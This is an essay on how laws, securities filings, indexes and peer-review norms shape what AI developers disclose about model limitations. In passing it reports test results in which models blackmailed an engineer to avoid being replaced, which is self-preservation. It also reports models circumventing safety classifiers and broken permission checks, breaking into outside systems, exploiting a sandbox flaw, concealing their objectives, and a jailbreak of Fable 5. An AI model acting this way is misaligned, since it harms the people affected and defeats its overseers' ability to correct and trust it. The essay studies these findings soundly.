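Newer laws on frontier AI require some disclosures in advance, whereas lawsuits punish a bad disclosure after the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes the law's two main parts as public disclosure of safety protocols and a channel for reporting major incidents to the state.

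SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may publish the report as part of a system card.

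Under this rule, publishing a card late can break the law unless the developer has published the required items elsewhere by launch. Labels such as "experimental" are also of limited use under the statute, because a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A "preview" offered to students across the country would be hard to fit into that exception.

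SB 53 does not require developers to list limitations. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the threshold for catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damages of $1 billion. A chatbot that fails one distressed user at a time, as the Raines allege, falls below that threshold. Most faults that customers care about, such as an omitted drug allergy, also fall below it. A developer can comply fully and still publish boilerplate about everything below the threshold.

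The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full text for five years. This is much better than removing text without notice, because readers can see that something is missing and an investigator can later ask for it.

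SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban has a narrow exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A writer who records the basis for a risk rating can rely on this exception if the rating later proves wrong.

New York's governor has signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes such laws, includes it in the "AI Terrible Ten", its list of bad AI legislation, and objects to "mountains of paperwork". Illinois has taken the same approach in S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups the Illinois measure with those of California and New York, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as signs of a consensus on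 publishing safety frameworks. But a framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, so a reader who wants to know how a particular model fails still needs that model's card.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on limitations, but much of the information reaches a smaller audience. Developers of general-purpose models must give the businesses that build on them enough documentation to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations", and must give regulators technical documentation on request. Neither duty requires developers to publish the documentation in full. The accompanying code of practice asks signatories to give reasons for many of their judgements.

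| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

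The American penalties are small for companies of this size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. In the earlier invented example, a $1 million penalty would raise the expected cost of withholding only from $1.5 million to $1.55 million, still well below the $2 million cost of disclosure. A European fine of 3% of that quarter's revenue would be about $504 million. A developer could be fined this way for giving regulators incomplete or misleading information, but would not automatically be fined for publishing a card with little detail.

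The state laws may matter more as a source of evidence than of fines. Under these laws, developers make dated public statements and must keep the text they redact. California has so far brought its biggest case against a frontier developer under other laws. The cover of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, which are both far older than SB 53 and broad enough to cover conduct it does not mention. The New Republic reports that congressional Republicans and industry lobbyists have pushed for a federal override of the state laws.

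### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law puts stronger pressure on companies to be candid than any rule about model cards does. When a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement, Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if that document contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them.

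Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. The section is more than twice as long as the average system card in Campsie and colleagues' collection. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little consequence while it served as branding, but that the company faces legal liability when it makes the same warnings in a prospectus.

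A warning in a prospectus also protects the company, because investors who were told of a risk will find it harder to complain when it happens. Lawyers therefore tend to add risks to a prospectus, while a launch team has reasons to remove them from a card. Readers can compare Anthropic's filing with its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What it told readers of the card |
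|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | They are incomplete and people have got around them | The model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| Detecting misalignment | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure alignment "may decline" | The behavioural audit has "potential blind spots"; overall misaligned behaviour is slightly worse than in Claude Opus 5 |
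| Catastrophic harm | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low", where it had been "very low" |
| Unauthorised access | Four models broke into real outside systems during tests | In a separate incident, the model exploited a sandbox flaw to read files; Anthropic rated the severity low |

The filing's entry on catastrophic harm covers advanced AI in general, including systems that do not exist yet, while the card's entry rates the risk from Anthropic's current models, so the two only appear to contradict each other. Still, someone who read only the filing would come away with a very different impression of the company from someone who read only the card. The filing is better on consequences. It warns that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, according to *Anthropic’s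 S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The card is better on rates and test conditions, the information a customer can act on.

Commentators disagree about how candid the filing is. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning". Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business risks. A passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) partly supports him. In it, Anthropic says "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company about existential risk, but an investor cannot tell from this wording whether management shares them.

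Elsewhere the filing directly acknowledges past events, stating that safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter legally. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's investor reports had described a privacy failure as a possibility, and the plaintiffs alleged that its managers already knew of one. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. A card has the same defect if it says a model "may" do something its testers have already seen it do.

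Once a company's shares trade publicly, its system cards could also become evidence in investors' lawsuits. For ordinary statements to the market, the main anti-fraud rule punishes half-truths but not pure silence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024). The court's example of a half-truth was a child who ate a whole cake and told his parents he had dessert. A developer that reports its good results on self-harm and omits the bad ones therefore takes a greater risk under this rule than one that doesn't mention the subject at all.

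Warnings to investors can also end up in complaints. Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund quoted the passage about insurance in a complaint that same week.

### Drafting with less exposure and the same information

A lawyer can make a card safer by deleting things. Often a more precise sentence would work as well. The examples below are invented.

| Draft | Redraft |
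|---|---|
| "The model handles self-harm requests safely (100%)." | "The model gave an acceptable answer to all 500 single prompts. We have not tested longer conversations." |
| "We test in secure environments with constant monitoring." | "We test in a sandbox. Automatic monitors covered 96% of test runs in May; staff review alerts on weekdays." |
| "The model may occasionally bypass a safeguard." | "The model bypassed a safeguard in 7 of 80,000 monitored runs between March and May." |
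| "Summaries of long records are dangerously defective." | "Summaries of records over 20 pages left out a drug allergy in 36 of 400 cases." |

The redrafts of the first two sentences limit an assurance to what the developer checked. If OpenAI had described its test environments this way, California would have had less basis for calling the description misleading, and staff might have noticed the unmonitored runs while writing it. The third redraft reports something that happened instead of something that could happen. The fourth removes a verdict that a plaintiff could quote and that doesn't help a hospital judge when to worry. Each redraft gives the reader more to act on. If a developer can't write the more precise version because nobody knows the monitoring rate, the card should disclose that the rate is unknown.

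Dating each finding also helps. "As of 3 June, we had not tested languages other than English" stays true after the developer runs the test in July, whereas "the model has no known weaknesses in other languages" may become false even if nobody edits the card. When a later card gives an older model a worse score, the writer should explain whether the questions, the grading or the length of the conversations changed, and when the developer first saw the result. This explanation would have answered the question that paragraph 113 of the Raine complaint leaves open.

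The people who write the card should work from the same log of failures as those who write to investors and regulators. If a company tells investors in its prospectus that models conceal their objectives but leaves this out of the card, a plaintiff can show the omission by comparing the two documents. Where the company has to withhold a detail, such as the steps for defeating a safeguard, the card can say that it has done so and why, as SB 53 already requires for catastrophic risks. For example, the card could warn customers without telling attackers what to do by saying, "We found a method that defeats this filter in about one attempt in ten and are withholding the steps."

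Legal review can reduce candour if a company uses it to hide test results. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects a request for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer into a test report protects it less than many engineers suppose. Lawyers do more good by asking the writer for the evidence behind each assurance, and by recording which limitations they remove and why.

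Some limitations also have to be disclosed outside the card. A hospital's software buyer may read in the card that the model leaves things out when it summarizes long records, but the nurse who reads the summary will not. The developer can show a warning on the screen when a record passes 20 pages, which is more likely to prevent an injury and to count as a warning in court.

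## What competition and publicity do to disclosure

Like plaintiffs' lawyers, other readers can use a developer's admissions against it. Competitors can learn from a card how a product works. Customers can compare a card that lists faults with one that lists none, and buy the product that seems to have fewer. Journalists can pick the most alarming finding out of 200 pages and put it in a headline. In the earlier decision rule, all of these raise C, the cost of disclosing a limitation, but they require different remedies.

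| Who uses the disclosure | What the developer may lose | Would it help if every competitor had to disclose the same thing? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors | A method or data source that others can copy | Only partly, because each developer still gives its methods away |
| Customers | Sales to a competitor that has the same fault and kept quiet | Yes |
| Journalists and politicians | Its reputation, or permission to sell the model | Somewhat, because a fault that all models share says less about one company |

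Suppose two developers sell software that summarises patient records, and their products leave out drug allergies equally often. Hospitals spend $10 million a year on the two. The figures are invented and show one developer's annual sales in millions of dollars.

| | Competitor discloses the fault | Competitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses the fault | 5 | 3 |
| Developer stays silent | 7 | 5 |

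The developer sells $2 million more by staying silent, whatever the competitor does. Both therefore stay silent, and the hospitals don't learn about the limitation. If a rule made both disclose, each would still sell $5 million, and the hospitals would know to check for allergies.

The example assumes that hospitals must buy one of the two products, that they take silence as a good sign, and that the products are equally bad. Hospitals that were fully suspicious of silence would prefer the frank developer, but the laboratory experiments described earlier suggest that many buyers are not suspicious enough. If one product were worse, its developer would lose sales under the rule and would have reason to oppose it.

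### What vendors told American cities

Companies that sell AI to local governments in the United States have described these pressures to researchers. State and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023. Vendors must complete its AI FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to member agencies. The form has 23 open questions about a system's purpose, training data, test results and governance. More than 300 public bodies use the form, and the coalition keeps a searchable public register of the answers. Its reviewers mainly check that a FactSheet is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

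In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the FactSheet answers from 1 to 3 on a scale the Center for Democracy and Technology had designed for documents about public-sector AI.

Vendors did best on the limits of use, where 16 of the 39 FactSheets earned the top mark, but that mark depended largely on saying clearly what the product was for, which also helps to sell it. 22 FactSheets received the lowest mark on training data. One vendor stated only that it had "collected" its data "with proprietary methods", and another that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images".

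Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, though 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. Some of the remaining vendors gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none reported results on a public dataset. Several answered the question about performance with a business benefit, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time".

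The vendors had several reasons for writing this way. Many treated the public register as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. The same vendor expected competitors to read it too. "Everything's FOIAed," it told the researchers, meaning that anyone can use public-records laws such as the Freedom of Information Act to request what a company sends to a government. Another vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Vendors feared that details of a product's prompts, or of how they had adapted an existing model, could let competitors work out how they had built it. These fears most affected small firms without much legal support.

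Some gaps were unrelated to competition and arose because many vendors build on a larger company's model and can't describe training data they have never seen. They suggested that the form should let them pick the underlying model from a list, since "everyone is using GPT".

Openness sometimes helped vendors. The vendor that worried about public-records requests also said that, in its experience, companies that shared more with state and local governments got better opportunities. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that "felt safe in the relationship with us" and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". That vendor gave an honest answer that "wasn't perfect", and the two worked on the system together. This is the buyer's account of a single vendor, so it only weakly suggests that trust makes vendors more candid.

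The study has other limits. The researchers volunteered in the coalition while they studied it, which helped them understand the participants but may have made critics of the form less forthcoming. Most of the vendors had fewer than 200 employees, so their worries may differ from those of a frontier developer. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much more the vendors would have written if competitors could not read it.

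### What trade secrecy can explain

Fear of copying explains some of these omissions better than others. A competitor that learned a vendor's prompts or data sources could imitate its product. Learning that the product omits a drug allergy from 9% of long summaries would not help it do that, though its sales staff could cite the figure to hospitals. Fear of copying is therefore a poor explanation for why 21 FactSheets contain no results. Fear of comparison is a better one, and some vendors may not have tested their products.

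A few limitations reveal something about how a developer built its model. For example, poor results in Portuguese suggest that the training data contained little Portuguese. Publishing test questions also gives competitors work that was expensive to produce. In both cases, the developer can still publish the failure rate and withhold the details that a competitor could use.

Public-records laws are also less of a threat than the vendors supposed. Cities come under state laws rather than the federal Act, and most of those laws also protect trade secrets. But a vendor may have to mark the trade secrets in its submission and defend the claim later, so a small firm may find it cheaper to write something vague.

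### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Comparison can also push companies to disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in October 2023, scores the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and usage. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped that showing companies how they compared with their competitors would "motivate them to improve".

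| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | From public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | From reports that companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | From seven company reports; the researchers compiled the other six |

These averages are a poor guide to the trend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the rise in 2024 to the change of method, because the reports let companies disclose information they had not made public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, altered 36 and kept nine. They also made several harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model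 could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Four companies also joined the index in 2025, and their scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14 pulled the average down. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. The harder indicators may account for that six-point drop. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the changed criteria, but the scores are weaker evidence of a decline than its title suggests.

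Some of the individual declines are harder to dismiss. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025.

The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on the model's risks, so it asks for more information before buying. But with only four companies in the group, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places with 95, 72 and 66, while Amazon scored 39, slightly below the overall average. But one company that refused to take part argued that this kind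 of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

IBM's score also weakens the trade-secrecy argument against disclosure. The company satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including the sources of its licensed data, and it put the cost of one Granite model at about $10 million. Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. IBM has less to protect than a company with a frontier model, but it evidently thinks openness helps it sell, since it advertises the models as offering "enterprise-grade trust".

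Competition for a good ranking seems to have little effect on the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. OpenAI and Anthropic scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators.

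The index also measures more than candour. In 2025 the researchers merged a separate group of indicators on limitations into the group on risks. A company can therefore earn most of the 100 points by describing its data, hardware and policies without naming a serious fault. The individual indicators are a better guide to candour than the total score. Twelve of the 13 companies tested their models' capabilities before release and published the results at launch, which helps to sell the models. Only four did the same for risks, where published results can lead to lawsuits.

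The researchers' attention has led to some new disclosures. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. But such an index works best when companies cooperate, and fewer now do. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December.

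### When the frankest finding becomes the headline

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 4 that described a test in which the model played an office assistant at an invented company. It read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers deliberately left it only two options, accepting its replacement or blackmailing the engineer. Even when it read that the new system shared its values, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic added that the model preferred ethical methods, such as pleading with decision-makers by email, when the scenario allowed them.

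TechCrunch's headline that day said the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC ran a similar one. Both articles explained that the scenario was fictional, but someone who read only the headlines could have thought Claude had threatened a real person.

Readers could also have concluded that Claude was more dangerous than competing models, whose developers had reported no such result. Four weeks after the headlines about Claude, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Claude's competitors had therefore looked safer in May only because nobody had published the same test of their models.

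In April 2026 Anthropic made a different kind of alarming disclosure when it announced that its new Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first, to give them time to repair their software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone.

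Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. In a demonstration it had seen, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had been open about this weakness when it launched the model, saying that its safeguards were stronger than any before them but that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably not yet possible.

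Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that the tip came from Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's biggest investors and also develops its own models. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that access returned around 1 July, after Anthropic added a new classifier to block attempts to exploit the model. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the Commerce Department never explained the controls.

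Stan (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that no other AI company has had its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". Her timeline shows that the warnings came before the shutdown, but not that they caused it. The apparent trigger was a jailbreak that someone else reported, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Months of warnings about the model's hacking ability may have made officials quicker to treat a jailbreak as a national security matter, but this is a guess without the government's reasons.

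Anthropic was also criticised that week for hiding a limitation from users. Fable 5 had "invisible" guardrails that made it less capable when people used it to develop frontier AI models, for example to build training pipelines or design chips. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called this "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised two days after the launch. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported a reversal of the policy the same day. In the terms of the decision rule, concealment led to a loss almost at once. But these users were AI researchers, who know how a good model should perform, whereas a hospital might take months to notice weaker answers.

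### Whether candour cost anything

Nobody appears to have measured how many sales a developer lost because of a candid card. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had grown from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion in August, a period that includes the blackmail headlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the figure rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, although two of Anthropic's most capable models were unavailable for almost three weeks in between.

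These figures rule out a collapse in sales but not a smaller loss. If a frank card cost Anthropic 2% of its revenue, that would be $1.3 billion a year at the July rate, and nobody could see the loss in numbers growing this fast. A better test would vary what customers read about a model's faults while holding the model constant. The experiment that added cards to Hugging Face models came closest, but it measured downloads and could not separate the effect of the limitations from that of the rest of the card.

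The June shutdown is weak evidence that companies are punished for candour. It is the clearest example of political repercussions, since it cut off every customer of the two models, but the government was responding to a jailbreak and could have given the same order to a less candid company with the same model.

Some commentators think alarming disclosures help a developer. Masnick thought the announcement of Mythos was probably somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but not magical. A warning that a model can find security flaws better than most experts is also a claim about its quality, and a company that wants its software checked may see it as a reason to buy.

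Developers who treated disclosure as marketing would publicise frightening strengths and leave out dull weaknesses. Anthropic's cards only partly fit this pattern. Its September 2026 card also reports that the model is more willing than recent ones to state falsehoods when an operator instructs it to, and that its safeguards block some harmless requests. Neither finding makes the model sound powerful, so readers who suspect marketing can look for faults like these. A card that warns of dangerous abilities but omits ordinary errors deserves more suspicion than one that covers both.

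A finding can be true even if a company publishes it for marketing. The greater risk is that publicity affects what developers choose to test. A company that disliked the headlines about blackmail could avoid more of them by no longer running such scenarios, and its card would then show fewer problems even if the model had not improved. Anthropic has kept publishing unflattering results from its alignment tests, but it has built its reputation on safety, so other companies may react differently.

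### Binding every competitor at once

In the hospital example, neither developer lost a sale when a rule made both disclose the fault. A rule has this effect only if it requires specific facts. The GovAI FactSheet was a condition of membership, but more than half of the vendors gave no performance results, because they could answer its open question about performance with an adjective or a claim about saving time. An instruction such as "Report how often the summary omits a drug allergy from these 400 records" would leave less room for such answers.

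New York City tried something closer to this with Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits with ratios calculated in a set way. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend studying whether such specific demands produce better disclosures. Early evidence is discouraging. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Developers used the same kind of discretion when they exempted models from a card by calling them "experimental".

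Shared tests would also change the press coverage. If every developer had run the blackmail scenario before launch and published how often its model resorted to blackmail, journalists in May 2025 could have compared results across competing models. The story might have been just as alarming, but it would not have singled out the company that ran the test.

Buyers and developers, as well as legislators, could impose shared tests. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 member organisations, and if they all refused to consider a product without test results, few vendors could leave the results out without losing business. The members of the Frontier Model Forum could agree on a common list of tests, although companies that choose their own tests may choose ones they expect to pass. The idea also has support beyond the usual advocates of regulation. Stanford HAI points out that Dean Ball, a former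 White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, has proposed transparency measures.

Developers will prepare for the tests on a common list, and the list can't cover every fault. A card would still need a space for other known failures, and a developer that disclosed them there would again look worse than one that didn't.

### Showing sensitive details to fewer readers

Some details would help attackers or competitors even if every developer published them. Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of information. The earlier example of a method that defeats a safety filter in about one attempt in ten shows how this could work.

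| Reader | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| The public | The filter fails in about 10% of attempts with one method; the developer has withheld the steps and given them to a named regulator |
| Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement | The types of request affected, and a setting that reduces the risk |
| The regulator and vetted testers | The full method, the test questions and the logs |

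The public version describes what goes wrong and how often, and only the restricted versions explain how to cause the failure. The same division works for trade secrets. A vendor can tell everyone that its product omits allergies from 9% of long summaries, but tell only an auditor how it adapted the underlying model.

Developers may be tempted to disclose known faults only in the restricted tier and leave boilerplate in the public one. European rules do little to prevent this, because the EU's code of practice only encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish the documentation they prepare for regulators and business customers. A stricter rule could require developers to list every known failure in the public version by type and frequency, and let them withhold only the details that would help someone exploit or copy the system.

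Recipients of a confidential disclosure must also be able to understand it. In the interviews about the FactSheet, both vendors and agencies acknowledged that an agency may lack the expertise to interpret a detailed technical answer. A vendor that expects public-records laws to require the release of its confidential answer will also write it as if it were public. Lawmakers could reassure vendors by clearly exempting methods, but not failure rates, from release.

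The GovAI Coalition already restricts access to some FactSheets and makes others public. Comparing the two groups would be an easy way to test whether vendors admit more when competitors cannot read the answers, though vendors that choose restriction may differ in other ways. Kuehnert and colleagues also suggest that governments share their experience of products with each other. A city whose chatbot gave residents wrong advice about building permits could then warn other cities before they signed a contract, even if the vendor had never mentioned the fault.

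## Promising that admitted limitations will not be punished

A city that wants a vendor to admit a fault could promise in advance that the vendor will not lose the contract for doing so. Since 2021, organisers of machine-learning conferences have similarly promised authors that reviewers will not penalise them for admitting limitations. Their experience is the closest available test of whether such a promise would get AI developers to disclose limitations in model and system cards.

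### What conferences tell authors and reviewers

NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sends papers to volunteer reviewers who recommend whether to accept them. An author who admits that a face detector fails in dim light gives those reviewers a reason to recommend rejection. In 2021 the conference introduced a checklist that asks, among other things, whether authors have described the limitations of their work. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced that reviewers would receive guidance that authors should be "rewarded, rather than punished" for admitting what is wrong with their work.

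In the next year's guidelines, NeurIPS (2022) told authors directly that reviewers "will be specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations." It acknowledged that authors may fear rejection if they are completely honest, but warned that it might be worse for them if reviewers find a limitation that the paper doesn't mention. It also appealed to authors to help build a norm of transparency. In the decision rule, the promise lowers C, the cost of disclosing. The warning reminds authors that p, the chance of exposure, is high when experts are looking for faults. The appeal to norms falls outside the rule because it asks authors to consider more than their own losses.

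ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the main natural language processing conferences, gives authors the same passage word for word. *REAL ML* (2022), a guidance tool for authors, repeats the warning about undisclosed limitations and advises them to explain why their research has merit despite its faults.

The 2026 instruction to reviewers is slightly weaker than the promise to authors. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that authors should "in general" be rewarded rather than punished for being open about limitations. Some qualification is unavoidable, because a reviewer can't ignore an admitted error in the main proof. But authors can't know in advance which limitations a reviewer will treat as exceptions.

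The guidelines for the Evaluations and Datasets track (NeurIPS, 2026) repeat the instruction but refer to a single part of the review form for "Limitations/Weaknesses". A reviewer filling in that part could easily copy a paper's stated limitations into it as criticisms. ACL Rolling Review warns its reviewers against this in a list of common mistakes, under the heading "Limitations != weaknesses" ("!=" means "are not the same as"). A reviewer who thinks an admitted limitation invalidates the work has to argue the case.

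Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has also let authors report common problems with a review to the area chair, who judges the report and takes it into account when summarising the reviews. NeurIPS threatens sanctions for grossly negligent reviews, such as placeholders, but a careful and polite reviewer could mark an author down for admitting limitations and not be sanctioned.

### Whether reviewers keep the promise

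No published study appears to have compared reviewers' scores for the same paper with and without an admitted limitation. NeurIPS's public records are a poor substitute, because the conference publishes the reviews of accepted papers but those of rejected papers only if the authors ask. Outsiders would therefore probably never see the reviews of a paper rejected for admitting a limitation.

The nearest evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, compared the submitted and published versions of 446 clinical trial reports. The average number of sentences acknowledging limitations rose from 2.48 to 3.87, though the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between journals and authors. Of the 202 manuscripts that mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned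 at least one after review. Only eight of the other 244 lost all of theirs. So reviewers and editors seem to ask for limitations more often than they discourage them. But the study covered only published papers, and the researchers suggest comparing them with rejected ones to see whether admitting limitations affects acceptance.

Readers may be more forgiving than authors fear. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read a research abstract with or without a short limitations section. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the results was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring for authors but less so for patients, because a warning that leaves readers' confidence unchanged may not have informed those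 readers. The clinicians also weren't deciding whether to publish the research, and a reviewer looking for reasons to reject a paper might react differently.

AI reviewers are more likely than human ones to repeat the limitations authors admit. Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, took 500 papers with stated limitations and found that AI-written reviews overlapped with those limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) also describes models that reproduce the authors' own list when asked for limitations. The models Ye and colleagues tested are now old, and a reviewer can repeat a limitation without lowering the score for it. Still, an author who expects an AI reviewer has a reason to list only trivial faults, since the review may repeat those instead of raising more serious ones.

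*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three AI reviewers gave papers about the limitations of AI models lower scores than papers proposing new methods, even though human reviewers had scored the two groups equally. The lower-scored papers studied limitations as their subject, so the result does not show that AI reviewers penalise authors for admitting faults in their own work. But if a customer used AI to screen system cards, a similar bias could favour the developer that wrote less about failure.

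### Whether authors disclose more

In natural language processing, disclosure rose sharply after conferences made it compulsory. According to *What Limits Us?*, fewer than 10% of papers at two leading conferences had a separate limitations section when it was voluntary. The share rose to 97.8% at the first conference to require one, in late 2022, and reached 100% by late 2025. Earlier in 2022, ACL Rolling Review had introduced its checklist, which promised that admitted limitations would not be punished. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects using these figures, but the requirement alone is enough to explain nearly all of the rise.

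The required sections did not become longer. At ACL, one of the two conferences, the median section fell from 191 words in 2021 to 139 in 2025, while the average number of kinds of limitation rose from 2.44 to 2.89, so authors were explaining each kind in less detail. *BAGELS* (2025) observes that authors who have to acknowledge limitations sometimes resort to generic or irrelevant ones.

Many authors also write as though they still expect punishment. *What Limits Us?* looked at sentences that come directly before or after a limitation and are not limitations themselves. Of those that came after, 40.2% were about future work, compared with 32.8% if the order were random. Of those that came before, 17.5% reported strong results, compared with 11.8% if the order were random. Authors may be softening bad news because they distrust the promise, or they may just be following a habit of academic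 writing. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that named no limitation.

### An experiment that would isolate the promise

NeurIPS introduced its promise as part of a checklist with many other questions, and nobody appears to have tested the promise separately. Testing it would take one experiment on reviewers and another on authors.

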